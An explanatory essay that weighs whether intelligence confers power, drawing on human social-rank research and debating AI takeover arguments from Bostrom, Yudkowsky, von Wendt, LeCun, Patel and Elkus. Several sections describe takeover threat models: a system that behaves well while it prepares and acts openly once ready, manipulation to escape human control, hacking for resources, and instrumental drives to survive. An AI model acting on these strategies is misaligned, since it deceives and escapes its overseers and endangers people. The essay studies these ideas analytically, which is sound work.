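# Intelligence and the acquisition of power among humans and artificial agents

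## What intelligence, power and dominance mean

Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect that systems more capable than humans would come to rule humanity. Critics reply that the cleverest people do not rule human societies today, and see no reason why cleverness would give a machine more power than it gives a person.

Both positions depend on a view of how mental abilities turn into control over others, and nearly all the evidence about that comes from studies of people. Psychologists have tested intelligence in roughly the modern way since 1905, when Alfred Binet devised thirty short tasks for French children. Anthropologists and social psychologists have studied who leads groups, who wins disputes and who backs down. Applying their findings to AI requires some care with terms, because writers on each side use "intelligence", "power" and "dominance" in several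 senses and sometimes switch between them within an argument.

### Intelligence as success and as a capacity

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would fit dogs, robots and chatbots as well as people, so they avoided listing human faculties and treated intelligence as the effect of whatever faculties an agent has. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, proposed a similar concept, "successful intelligence", which is the skill of attaining whatever one wants in life.

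Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals makes it hard to separate from power, which is largely success in getting what one wants. The most powerful ruler is then the most intelligent person by definition. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under this definition, no observation could count against the claim that intelligence brings power, so there is no need to investigate it.

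The definition is easier to defend than the Stalin example suggests. First, it refers to "a wide range of environments", and Stalin succeeded in only one, the Soviet party and state. His career there is poor evidence of how he would have fared as a trader or a shipwrecked sailor. A second defence takes resources into account. In *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, an online essay, the narrator imagines receiving ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The money would help the narrator achieve many more goals in many more settings, but hardly anyone would say it had made the narrator more intelligent. The essay proposes dividing an agent's success in reaching its goals by the resources it used.

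On that measure, Stalin gets less credit for what he achieved because he had an army and police. But intelligence measured this way no longer guarantees power, since an agent may use few resources very well and still have little power. The measure also requires deciding what counts as a resource. Money clearly does, and an office, a reputation and the trust of colleagues probably do too. Deducting all of these leaves little of what makes a ruler powerful.

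The alternative is to define intelligence by what a mind can do. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts describing intelligence as a very general mental capability, including reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for American children, defined it more narrowly as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Under these definitions, it is a question of fact whether people or machines with more intelligence gain more power, and how much more.

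Much of the disagreement over AI comes from mixing the two kinds of definition. An argument that AI systems will rule may start from their results in mathematics and programming, which are evidence of a capacity, and end with a system that gets its way whatever anyone does, which is success. Moving from capacity to success requires separate evidence. Critics can make a similar mistake when they point out that physicists do not run the world. This is a fair objection to someone who thinks skill in abstract reasoning is enough, but not to someone who uses "intelligence" to mean every skill that helps an agent get its way, including charm and cunning. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest, but adds that people usually leave the mental side of charisma out of their picture of intelligence,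 so politicians may be smarter than they seem.

Intelligence tests capture only part of this. They measure what is called cognitive ability in people, and Legg and Hutter describe them as among the most stable and reliable tests in psychology, with a good record of predicting academic performance. However, most of them set one-off problems and do not directly measure how well a person learns over time. IQ scores also measure performance relative to other people, which makes them an awkward scale for machines that might differ from people, and from each other, by very large factors.

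### Power and authority

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants when others want something else, through control of people, resources or institutions. John Wentworth uses the word more broadly in *Three Notions of “Power”*. His example is Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who in 1774 deliberately gave his wife and children cowpox to protect them from smallpox, twenty years before Edward Jenner popularized the technique. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that same year, despite his wealth and command. Wentworth counts Jesty's success as one kind of power, but it looks more like the use of knowledge, because Jesty did not have to make anyone else give way. Similarly, an AI system that found a cure for a disease would not thereby hold power over anybody.

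Wentworth's other cases do involve power over people, and they show that people cannot always convert one form of it into another. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received foreign envoys who made a show of submission, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than the ones they brought. By contrast, Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, presumably made a great deal of money when Facebook bought the company for a billion dollars in 2012, but he commanded hardly anyone, since it had 13 employees.

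Authority is power that comes with an office or role because others accept it as legitimate. A tax inspector can demand documents from a billionaire, but loses that power on retiring. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022), a review of research on social rank, points out that institutions give managers and other formal leaders legitimate control over rewards and punishments. This matters for the comparison with AI because authority belongs to the position, so a person of ordinary ability can have far more of it than a brilliant one.

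People fear that advanced AI could lead to decisive power, which is more extreme than the power of high office because no coalition of others could reverse its holder's decisions. Coalitions are a serious obstacle to anyone seeking such power. Zeng and colleagues recount that present-day hunter-gatherer communities respond to a bully with criticism and ridicule, then ostracism, and as a last resort execution. Language lets the weaker members plan together, and projectile weapons make it much easier for them to bring down someone stronger.

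### Dominance and prestige

Researchers who study social rank distinguish two ways of gaining it, dominance and prestige. A person gains dominance through force, threats or intimidation, and others yield out of fear. Prestige is standing that others freely grant to someone whose skill or knowledge is useful to them. People avoid a dominant person where they can, but seek out a prestigious one so that they can learn from that person.

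Zeng and colleagues describe a study in which Patricia Hawley and her colleagues gave pairs of German children aged 8 to 11 a new and attractive toy and watched who got to play with it while the other looked on. Some children used dominance, winning the toy by pushing or slapping their partner, grabbing it or hurling insults. Others got just as much time with it by helping, offering advice and showing how to do something useful, which Zeng and colleagues classify as prestige.

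The same person can have both prestige and dominance. Shamans in small-scale societies tend to be both respected and feared, and a manager may owe the job to expertise and still have the power to dismiss people. Researchers disagree about how much dominance matters among adults. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) asked people in a range of large societies what raises a person's social influence, and found that the ability and willingness to inflict costs added little or nothing after accounting for the ability to provide benefits. Zeng and colleagues object that the survey's wording, and even more so its translations, made respondents think of prestige. They add that dominance had an important role in a reanalysis, though a smaller one than prestige, and cite a study of ethnographic records in which coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of traditional societies. Their case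 that dominance still matters is convincing, but it does not show that dominance matters more than prestige.

Prestige does not always go to the people who know most. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) found both prestige and dominance hierarchies in existing groups, and neither was related to members' knowledge of the task. People have to judge someone's skill before they can defer to it, and they often rely on status cues, which are visible traits or behaviours, such as height, sex, race, dress or confident speech, from which people infer rank or competence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that displays of confidence can win someone an undeserved reputation, particularly in large societies where people deal briefly with strangers and have little else to judge them by.

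Writers on AI use the word "dominance" much more loosely. Wentworth uses it for an emperor's position at the top of a chain of command, a good part of which is authority. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, another LessWrong post, calls any conflict between agents with different goals a "Game of Dominance" and counts patient cooperation among the ways to win it. In that post, the word means power in general. Research on whether bullies get ahead at work is weak evidence about dominance in that sense.

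### Standard deviation and correlation

Studies of who gains power usually report two statistics, one of which is the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread around an average. IQ scores have an average of 100 and, on the scale common in the United States, an SD of 15. A person with an IQ of 115 is therefore one SD above average and scores higher than about 84 people in 100. A person with an IQ of 130, two SDs above average, scores higher than about 98 in 100.

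A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. At 1 all the data fall on a rising line, at -1 they all fall on a falling line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) found a correlation of 0.01 between dominance and prestige. Knowing how much group members feared someone did not help predict how much they respected that person.

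To picture a correlation between 0 and 1, imagine a city of a million people in which scores for cognitive ability and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3 (a figure invented for this example). Residents with an IQ of 115 are one SD above average in ability, and on average they will be 0.3 SDs above average in power. About 62 in 100 of them will have more power than the typical resident, and 38 will have less. If ability and power were unrelated, 50 in 100 would have more.

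With a correlation of 0.3, the best guess for the IQ of the most powerful person in the city is only a little above 120, while the highest scorer will be near 170. The critics' observation that the cleverest do not rule would therefore hold in this city too, so it cannot on its own show that ability makes no difference.

A correlation of this kind does not establish a cause, since a third factor, such as wealthy parents, may raise both scores. A straight line that fits ordinary people also may not hold at the extremes, where both rulers and advanced AI systems would lie.

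### Ability, motive and opportunity

Knowing who holds power does not explain why they hold it. The claim that more capable AI systems would come to rule combines three claims, about ability, motive and opportunity: that the systems could gain power if they tried, that they would try, and that people and institutions would let them. Each could be false while the others are true.

People often have the ability, the desire or the opportunity to gain power without having all three. The heir to a throne has the opportunity from birth, whether or not they have the talent or the wish to rule. A gifted strategist may want power badly, but law or prejudice may block every route to it.

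In an interview that Billy Perrigo discusses in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it a fallacy to suppose that an intelligent system wants to take control, and added that in international politics "it's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs". The first claim is about motive, while the remark about chiefs is about who holds power. That remark is weak evidence about who is able to gain power, especially if LeCun is right that many very clever people have no desire to be anyone's boss, since those people may never have tried.

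His opponents can make the same mistake in the other direction. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* argues that a system with no instinct to dominate might still seek power as a means to some other goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If correct, this would give the system a motive to seek power but not the ability to win it. The post argues for that ability separately, citing advantages such as processing speed and the ability to copy itself. It also concedes that money, trust, a role in an organisation and good looks help people win power.

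Ability and opportunity can affect one another, which makes them harder to separate in practice than in theory. The same post suggests that people might willingly give a capable system more decisions to make because it is useful, in which case its ability would have created its opportunity. Ability, motive and opportunity still require different kinds of evidence. A high score on a programming test is evidence of what a system can do. Learning about its motive would require watching what it does when it could take more access than its task requires. Opportunity depends on the people in charge, who may refuse to let even a very able system move money or sign contracts.

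## The case that more capable AI systems would become dominant

The best-known argument that AI systems could gain power over people starts by comparing humans with other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends largely on what people do to their forests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Oxford Martin School's page on the book, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains". If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans.

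The argument, in which "dominant" means powerful in general, runs as follows:

1. Humans decide what happens to animals that are stronger and faster than they are.
2. They can do this because of their brains, since their bodies give them no advantage.
3. Machines could come to exceed human mental abilities by a margin as large as the one between humans and those animals.
4. Such machines would then decide what happens to humans.

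Few people dispute that humans control the fate of large animals, although rats and mosquitoes thrive despite human efforts to get rid of them. Comparing humans with other animals can help answer whether intelligence explains this control, and whether machines that exceeded human intelligence by a similar margin would gain control over humans. It can't help answer whether such machines will ever exist, which is a question about engineering.

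### Minds as the source of weapons and money

In his essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, retells human evolution from the viewpoint of someone who judges animals by their bodies. Five million years ago, predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. No species had an ultimate weapon, and each kept to its own niche. The ancestors of humans, whom he calls the "Squishy Things", had no armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. They needed steel to cut stone, but no steel blades existed, and their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal. Someone judging them by their bodies would have ruled out their ever making swords, let alone nuclear weapons.

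Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to ask how an AI system could do anything without a robot body. Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where a machine would get money. He replies that people had to invent guns, and that money exists because people imagined it and still believe in it.

His essay is a good answer to the view that a mind without a strong body must be harmless, but it gives less support to the claim that a superior mind would defeat opponents who already have guns. Human intelligence produced the gun, but only after a very long time, and a clever person without one can still lose to a less clever person who has one.

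Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's thesis is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nerds do not run the world, but they define intelligence as "the property that separates humans from mice". This includes a speaker's ability to move a crowd and a soldier's ability to aim a rifle, as well as skill at chess or engineering.

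A fair reply to critics who compare professors with politicians is that both have nearly all the abilities that separate humans from mice. But an AI system that is brilliant at mathematics has only some of those abilities, and may be unable to persuade a crowd.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the supplement, defines intelligence as the work of predicting, or anticipating what one will observe, and steering, or bringing about a chosen outcome. The chess program Stockfish steers extremely well, since it reaches checkmate whatever a human opponent tries. An article in the magazine Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that including steering in the definition assumes the conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot clear the traffic.

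Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction requires steering. For example, physicists who want to predict the world better have to design experiments, and may find halfway through that they need stronger magnets. This is a good reason to expect powerful predictors to make plans, but a system can plan well in one setting and have no influence outside it, as the chess engine Stockfish does.

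In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, MIRI itself grants that the link between intelligence and power is trivial if "intelligence" means a kind of power. Supporters who mean a capacity to reason, learn and plan have to explain how that capacity would give AI systems control.

### Bostrom's list of skills

Bostrom offers such an explanation in his book. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world.

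| Skill | How it would help a system take control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force and means of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover |

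A system would not need all six abilities at the start. If it were very good at AI research, for example, it might build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom describes a possible sequence in which researchers make a system that helps improve itself, until it does most of that work and its abilities grow very quickly. The system then forms a long-term plan, behaves well while it prepares, and acts openly only when it is ready.

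Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system that could out-hack any one company would not qualify. A system that met this standard in strategy, hacking and weapons research would have something close to decisive power. Bostrom's list of superpowers is therefore most useful as an account of what a system would need to gain such power. Whether any system could get so far ahead of everyone else is a separate question, and his answer depends heavily on rapid self-improvement.

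AI systems might also gain control more gradually, if power and resources are more available to them than to the average human. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes this possibility in the argument it sets out and then questions. No system would need a superpower for this to happen, but people would have more time to notice and object.

One member of the reading group worried about an AI trader that gathered trillions of dollars and used the money to gain power elsewhere. Another replied that governments would shut the stock markets before they let a single trader become so dominant, and that people would go back to buying shares in person and on paper. Yudkowsky's point about money supports this reply. If money works only because people accept it, they can stop accepting it from a machine they fear.

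Bostrom also argues that human-level intelligence would be enough to take over much of the reachable universe if those who had it were patient, united and without opponents. On this view, people are held back mainly by their conflicts with one another. But assuming no opponents removes the hardest part of the problem for an AI system, which would have billions of potential opponents.

### The Game of Dominance

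Karl von Wendt replies to LeCun in his LessWrong post *The Game of Dominance*. He defines the game as any conflict between agents with different goals. It has no rules, so players can do anything they are capable of, and the winner is the one that gets closest to its goal.

To have a goal in his sense, an agent must compare possible future states of the world and choose its actions accordingly. A lion stalking an antelope does this, because it expects the antelope to run if it notices the lion. The antelope may run by reflex, without a goal in this sense. Some animals also deceive their opponents, like a bird that lures a fox away from its chicks by pretending to have a broken wing.

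Von Wendt thinks humans came to control other species because they are so good at predicting the effects of their own behaviour, which lets them trick an animal or make a tool that overpowers it. He calls this ability "intelligence" and expects AI systems to become far better at it than humans.

He concedes that money, connections and good looks also help people win, but answers that AI systems could one day be as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice. A system might also win by cooperating, and hiding that it was competing, until its position was secure, much as an aspiring dictator first gains the public's trust.

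The concession weakens von Wendt's argument more than he acknowledges. Money and connections are resources, and humans would start the conflict with almost all of them. A chess player left with only a king may foresee defeat perfectly and still be unable to prevent it. A system that was better at prediction would have to use that skill to gain resources before its opponents used their own resources to stop it.

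Calling every conflict a game with one winner also hides the fact that both sides can do well. In a comment under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another LessWrong post, a reader brings up the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often avoid serious fights. Suppose that two animals want something worth 2 points. Hawks fight for it, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs 4 points. Doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. (The numbers are invented for this example.)

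When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and loses 1 point on average. A hawk that meets a dove gains 2 points and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 1 point each. If hawks are rare, they do better than doves and their numbers grow. If they are common, they keep injuring one another and their numbers fall. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, with both gaining half a point per meeting on average.

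The reader adds that the less intelligent side can even win. Suppose two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, a rational opponent who sees this will swerve. The first driver wins by giving up a choice, which takes no great intelligence.

These games show that the side that predicts better does not always win. However, each side in them can seriously harm the other, which a gorilla can hardly do to people with rifles. The games are a better guide to a world where AI systems and humans have roughly equal power than to one where the systems are already far ahead.

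Uncertainty also limits the value of prediction. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a question on LessWrong, suggests that important decisions may depend on information nobody has. A far more intelligent agent might then choose a plan with a 48% chance of success where a human would choose one with 45%. This is plausible for a single decision under time pressure, but less convincing when the agent has time to investigate first, since knowing what to find out is part of intelligence.

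### Other pairs of animals

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that greater intelligence does not generally bring control among other species. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but these cats sometimes kill them. Chimpanzees also do not reshape their surroundings on a large scale for their own purposes. Human dominance over gorillas is therefore a single case, and the author suspects that it reflects a threshold that only humans have crossed. There may be another threshold between humans and future machines, but the author sees no reason to be 90% confident of that.

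Ernest Davis (2014) raises a similar objection to Bostrom's view in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. He points out that brains grew far more in size and complexity before humans appeared than during the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable increase in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to relate to a human as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

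Brain measurements support his general point. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a human's cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened. A chimpanzee's would cover one sheet, a monkey's a postcard and a rat's a stamp. The chimpanzee's cortex is much larger than the monkey's, but this does not give chimpanzees control over what happens to monkeys.

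Brain size is a poor measure of intelligence, though, because larger animals tend to have larger brains. The magazine Sapiens notes that a cow's brain is at least 200 times as large as a rat's and that cows do not seem any smarter. Researchers therefore compare the size of an animal's brain with the size they would expect for its body. On that measure, Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives humans a score of 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and monkeys up to 4.8. Dolphins score well but have no hands and live in water, where they could not make fire, so their lack of power may have little to do with their intelligence. Davis says there is no useful measure of intelligence across animals, which weakens both his own elephant example and Bostrom's mouse example.

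MIRI replies to Davis that the gap between advanced AI and humans could be much larger than the one between elephants and mice, because machines could have advantages, such as speed, that would be hard for evolution to produce. It concludes that we can learn little about machines from differences between mammals. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the difference between humans and gorillas, so the case for AI dominance has to rest on the particular advantages machines would have.

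### Language and accumulated knowledge

The LessWrong question mentioned above suggests that the threshold between humans and other animals was language. People have power over chimpanzees because of guns and metal cages, which many people developed by trial and error rather than from first principles. Language let each generation pass on what it had learned. Chimpanzees might have managed every individual step if they had also been able to pass on what they learned. An AI system would not have this advantage over humans, who already have language.

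The history of human power seems to fit this explanation. Another comment under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes David Chapman's *Better without AI*, which claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman says that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that greater innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the sharp rise in human power since the industrial revolution.

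Chimpanzees have some culture too, but it does not build up in the same way. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in less than 10,000 years. Stewart-Williams writes in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that the high point of chimpanzee culture 10,000 years ago was fishing for termites with twigs, and that it still is today.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that culture has shaped human bodies. He told Harvard Magazine (2023) that cooking is "a form of pre-digestion", which is why people have much smaller stomachs than expected for a primate of their size. A comment on LessWrong summarises further evidence from his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Chimpanzees outperform people on some tests of working memory. European explorers died in places where they could have survived by learning from local hunter-gatherers, and some small, isolated populations lost the ability to make complex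 technology such as boats. The explorers are especially good evidence for his view because there is no reason to think their brains were worse than the locals'.

Chapman goes too far in saying that early humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. As a member of the *Superintelligence* reading group pointed out, Stone Age humans, unlike chimpanzees, spread across the planet. They did so with stone tools, clothing and fire. But Chapman is right that brains cannot explain the industrial revolution. People in 1900 had far more power over nature than people in 1700, and two centuries was too short for evolution to make them much cleverer.

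Defenders of the AI argument reply that the ability to build up culture is itself a mental ability. Chimpanzees can spend their whole lives in zoos, surrounded by human speech and tools, without learning to make a lock. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book, credits human brains with producing complex social organisation and accumulating scientific and technical advances. This reply rebuts the view that culture is an alternative to intelligence, but it does not show that the important difference between humans and chimpanzees was general reasoning. A member of the reading group asked why it could not have been a more specific ability to store and share information.

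AI systems would not have to rebuild human culture from scratch. Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the systems start with much of what people have written down. This answers the objection that a machine would need thousands of years to repeat human history, but it does not give the machine an advantage over humanity, which wrote the text and can still read it. People facing an AI system would also have all of their own technology, along with armies and control of the system's electricity, whereas chimpanzees had no human technology when they faced humans.

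A system might still learn faster than people and surpass them. MIRI suggests imagining someone who travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. This person could conceivably become dominant without being any cleverer than the people already there. But much would depend on the technology they brought. One LessWrong commenter with a physics degree admits to having no idea how to make bronze. Someone with only knowledge would need other people to mine the ore, build the furnaces and follow instructions.

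### From one mind to a whole society

The species comparison shows that mental abilities can give one species lasting control over others that are physically stronger. It also shows that a species' body is a poor guide to what its mind might eventually do. But people hold their control over gorillas collectively. A person alone and unarmed in a forest has very little power over a gorilla, however clever they are.

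To be to humans what humans are to gorillas, an AI system or group of systems would have to outdo billions of people working with their accumulated knowledge and equipment, not just be more intelligent than any individual. Bostrom sets this standard for his superpowers. A system that fell short of it would be more like a brilliant person in a society of less brilliant ones, and studies of who gains power among people would then be more relevant than the comparison with gorillas.

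Gorillas also had no part in making humans, whereas people choose how to build an AI system, what to connect it to and whether to switch it on. Bostrom considers this first move humanity's one advantage. How much it helps depends partly on whether the system would try to gain power at all, which cannot be determined by comparing abilities.

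## The case that intelligence is not what makes anyone dominant

Yann LeCun is the best-known opponent of the view that intelligent machines would rule. He predicted on Twitter that AI systems will become more intelligent than humans, but that humans will still be the "apex species", by which he means the species that sets the overall agenda. He called equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. By "dominance" he means power in general, however someone gains it.

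His post combines four claims:

1. Among humans, the smartest people do not dominate the others.
2. The wish to dominate comes from evolution in social species and has nothing to do with intelligence.
3. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and most of these staff do not want the leader's job.
4. People will design AI systems to be like such staff.

Only the last claim is about AI, and it is a prediction about engineering. Even if the other three are all true, people could still build a system that takes power.

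The smartest people probably do not dominate, but this would also be true in the imaginary city described earlier, where ability and power are correlated. LeCun sometimes uses this observation as evidence about motive instead. According to Business Insider, he told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and mentioned Albert Einstein.

### Where the wish to dominate comes from

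LeCun thinks some people have a drive to dominate because humans evolved in groups with a hierarchy. He says chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives. Orangutans are very clever but lack such a drive, he says, because they are not a social species.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the argument more fully in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals an instinct to survive. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun expect them to serve whatever goals people set. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who similarly says that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

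Zador and LeCun's own examples fit LeCun's later account poorly. They note that female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Male orangutans live mostly alone but still occasionally fight over females. Social life therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone matters more than intelligence. They may be right, but these males are also competing for scarce mates. A commenter on *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* argues more generally that dominant behaviour, even in animals, is often a means of getting mates or food.

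Instrumental convergence could give a machine with no animal drives a similar motive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain and keeps its options open simply because this helps it do the job. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI*, 2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive. LeCun and Zador give a good reason not to expect machines to inherit our ambitions, but they do not address this possible motive.

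They also concede that intelligence was "key to social dominance" in the history of primates, so their argument is compatible with the view that intelligence makes an agent better at gaining power once the agent has a reason to want it.

### Staff who are smarter than their leaders

LeCun's comparison of AI systems to staff is persuasive because people so often lead staff who are smarter than they are. Harrison Dupré, in *Yann Thoughts*, quotes him as saying that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves, and asking why people would feel threatened by leading smarter machines. He repeats the comparison in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview about AI in science, where he says he expects AI systems to work like a staff of diligent research assistants. Even if they are better at research than we are, he says, "we will still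 be their boss".

He is right that people can direct others who are cleverer than they are, but penalties and rivalries do a lot to help them. An adviser who disobeys a minister may lose a salary and a reputation, and one who breaks the law may go to prison. Advisers' rival ambitions also make it hard for them to unite against their leader. An AI system has no salary to lose, and many copies of the same system might all pursue the same goal. People could switch off a disobedient system, which is a much harsher penalty than dismissal, but they would have to notice the disobedience in time.

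In the same interview, LeCun compares the relationship between scientists and AI systems to that between a PhD adviser and a student. He acknowledges that students, unlike AI systems, are supposed to become independent eventually. But he also says, about human scientists, that a laboratory that wants breakthroughs has to give them "a very long leash" and get out of their way. If the same were true of AI systems, their bosses would have to choose between getting the best work and keeping close control.

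Some subordinates do take over. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* replies to LeCun that dictators often start out as the clever member of staff. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, while Lenin still led the country. The job was largely administrative, but it let him appoint people who then owed him their careers. Such cases are rare compared with the number of advisers who serve loyally and retire. They don't show that clever staff are usually dangerous, only that years of useful service are weak evidence of what a subordinate would do with more power.

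LeCun answers that people will build AI systems without such ambitions. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he says that AI is not designed to compete with humans for resources, that survival is not its primary goal, and that humans will determine what it wants. A system like this would be a safe member of staff however intelligent it was. But the analogy assumes that its goals are already safe, and people who disagree with LeCun doubt that developers know how to make them so. LeCun and Zador mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a rule from science fiction that forbids robots to harm humans. Engineers would still need to know how to build a machine that obeys it.

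### Getting people to cooperate

Patel accepts that an AI system could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. He doubts that the kind of intelligence AI systems are gaining would bring them much power. In his view, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. (Patel thinks intelligence does much more for whole societies than for individuals.)

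Patel blames games such as Go and Diplomacy for giving people the wrong idea about what makes someone dominant. He says that such games are designed to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In Go, both players start with an empty board and have complete control over the stones they place. A real ruler may start with or without an army, and the army may refuse to march. Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another for control of a map of Europe, is a less convincing example because they have to win one another's trust, but even there generals never disobey orders.

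Patel also points out that developers make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong link between skill at these tasks and power. This is a reasonable warning against predicting political skill from a programming test. But the argument depends on what developers choose to train, and they could also train systems in negotiation or sales.

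A reader who replied to the essay argues that human power depends on combining talents that different people have. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless with people, and a politician may have little idea what technology could do. An AI system might have both kinds of understanding, and thousands of copies of it might work together. The reader says only that this is possible "in principle", but it weakens the inference from physicists to machines, because physicists usually have just one of these talents.

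Others objected that power can depend on many traits and still depend heavily on intelligence. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70, two standard deviations below average, could become president. If not, the office requires some minimum intelligence, even if having more doesn't help. Readers also disagreed about whether ten more IQ points would help Trump get his way or hinder him by making him rely less on instinct. Data on the ability of people who reach high office can help answer these questions, which thought experiments cannot settle.

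In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus discusses how hard it is to make people do what one wants. He uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word "friction" for the obstacles a plan meets in the world. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret. The informants, spies and officers he depended on told him what he wanted to hear, and he badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus complains that in stories about an AI takeover, only humans meet friction, while the machine's plans always work.

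People also cheat or resist systems that try to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers banded together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. During the Covid-19 pandemic, public health bodies had far more brains and computers than any individual, but they could not get many Americans to wear masks.

Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover stories. The mask example involved a task that needed most of a population to cooperate, but someone who wants money or access to a computer may need to fool only one person. Elkus quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that hackers and scammers have stolen huge sums and used blackmail without being physically present. Putin erred partly because he failed to find out what was true, and a more intelligent planner might have done better. Friction is a good reason to doubt any plan with many steps that all require people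 to behave as expected, but it is a weaker objection to a system that can try many small schemes and drop those that fail.

Elkus also gives the example that people are not clever enough to guarantee that even the machines they design will do as they are told. If he is right, LeCun cannot assume that AI systems will be obedient staff.

### Power held through keys

The LessWrong post on intelligence as privilege escalation offers a way to reconcile Patel's view with the belief that intelligence matters. It argues that people gain power by filling the world with locks to which they are the key. A rich person can spend a fortune because banks respond to that person's signature, passwords and identity documents. A king inherits a throne because the law recognises him as the heir. Neither has to be clever to use this power, and superior intelligence alone would not let someone else use it.

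Some keys to power are knowledge that reasoning cannot supply. For example, nobody can work out a long random password by thinking about its owner. An office is even harder to copy, because someone who knows everything a judge knows still cannot sentence anyone without being a judge.

In computing, privilege escalation means gaining access rights that a system's owner did not intend to give. A hacker might enter through an ordinary user's account and find a flaw that gives an administrator's rights. One suggestion is that intelligence works like this in society, as an ability to gain power that one was not supposed to have. Intelligence would then matter most while someone is rising, and much less once they have power. A survey of current rulers could miss much of its effect, especially if many of them inherited their position or rose with the help of family money.

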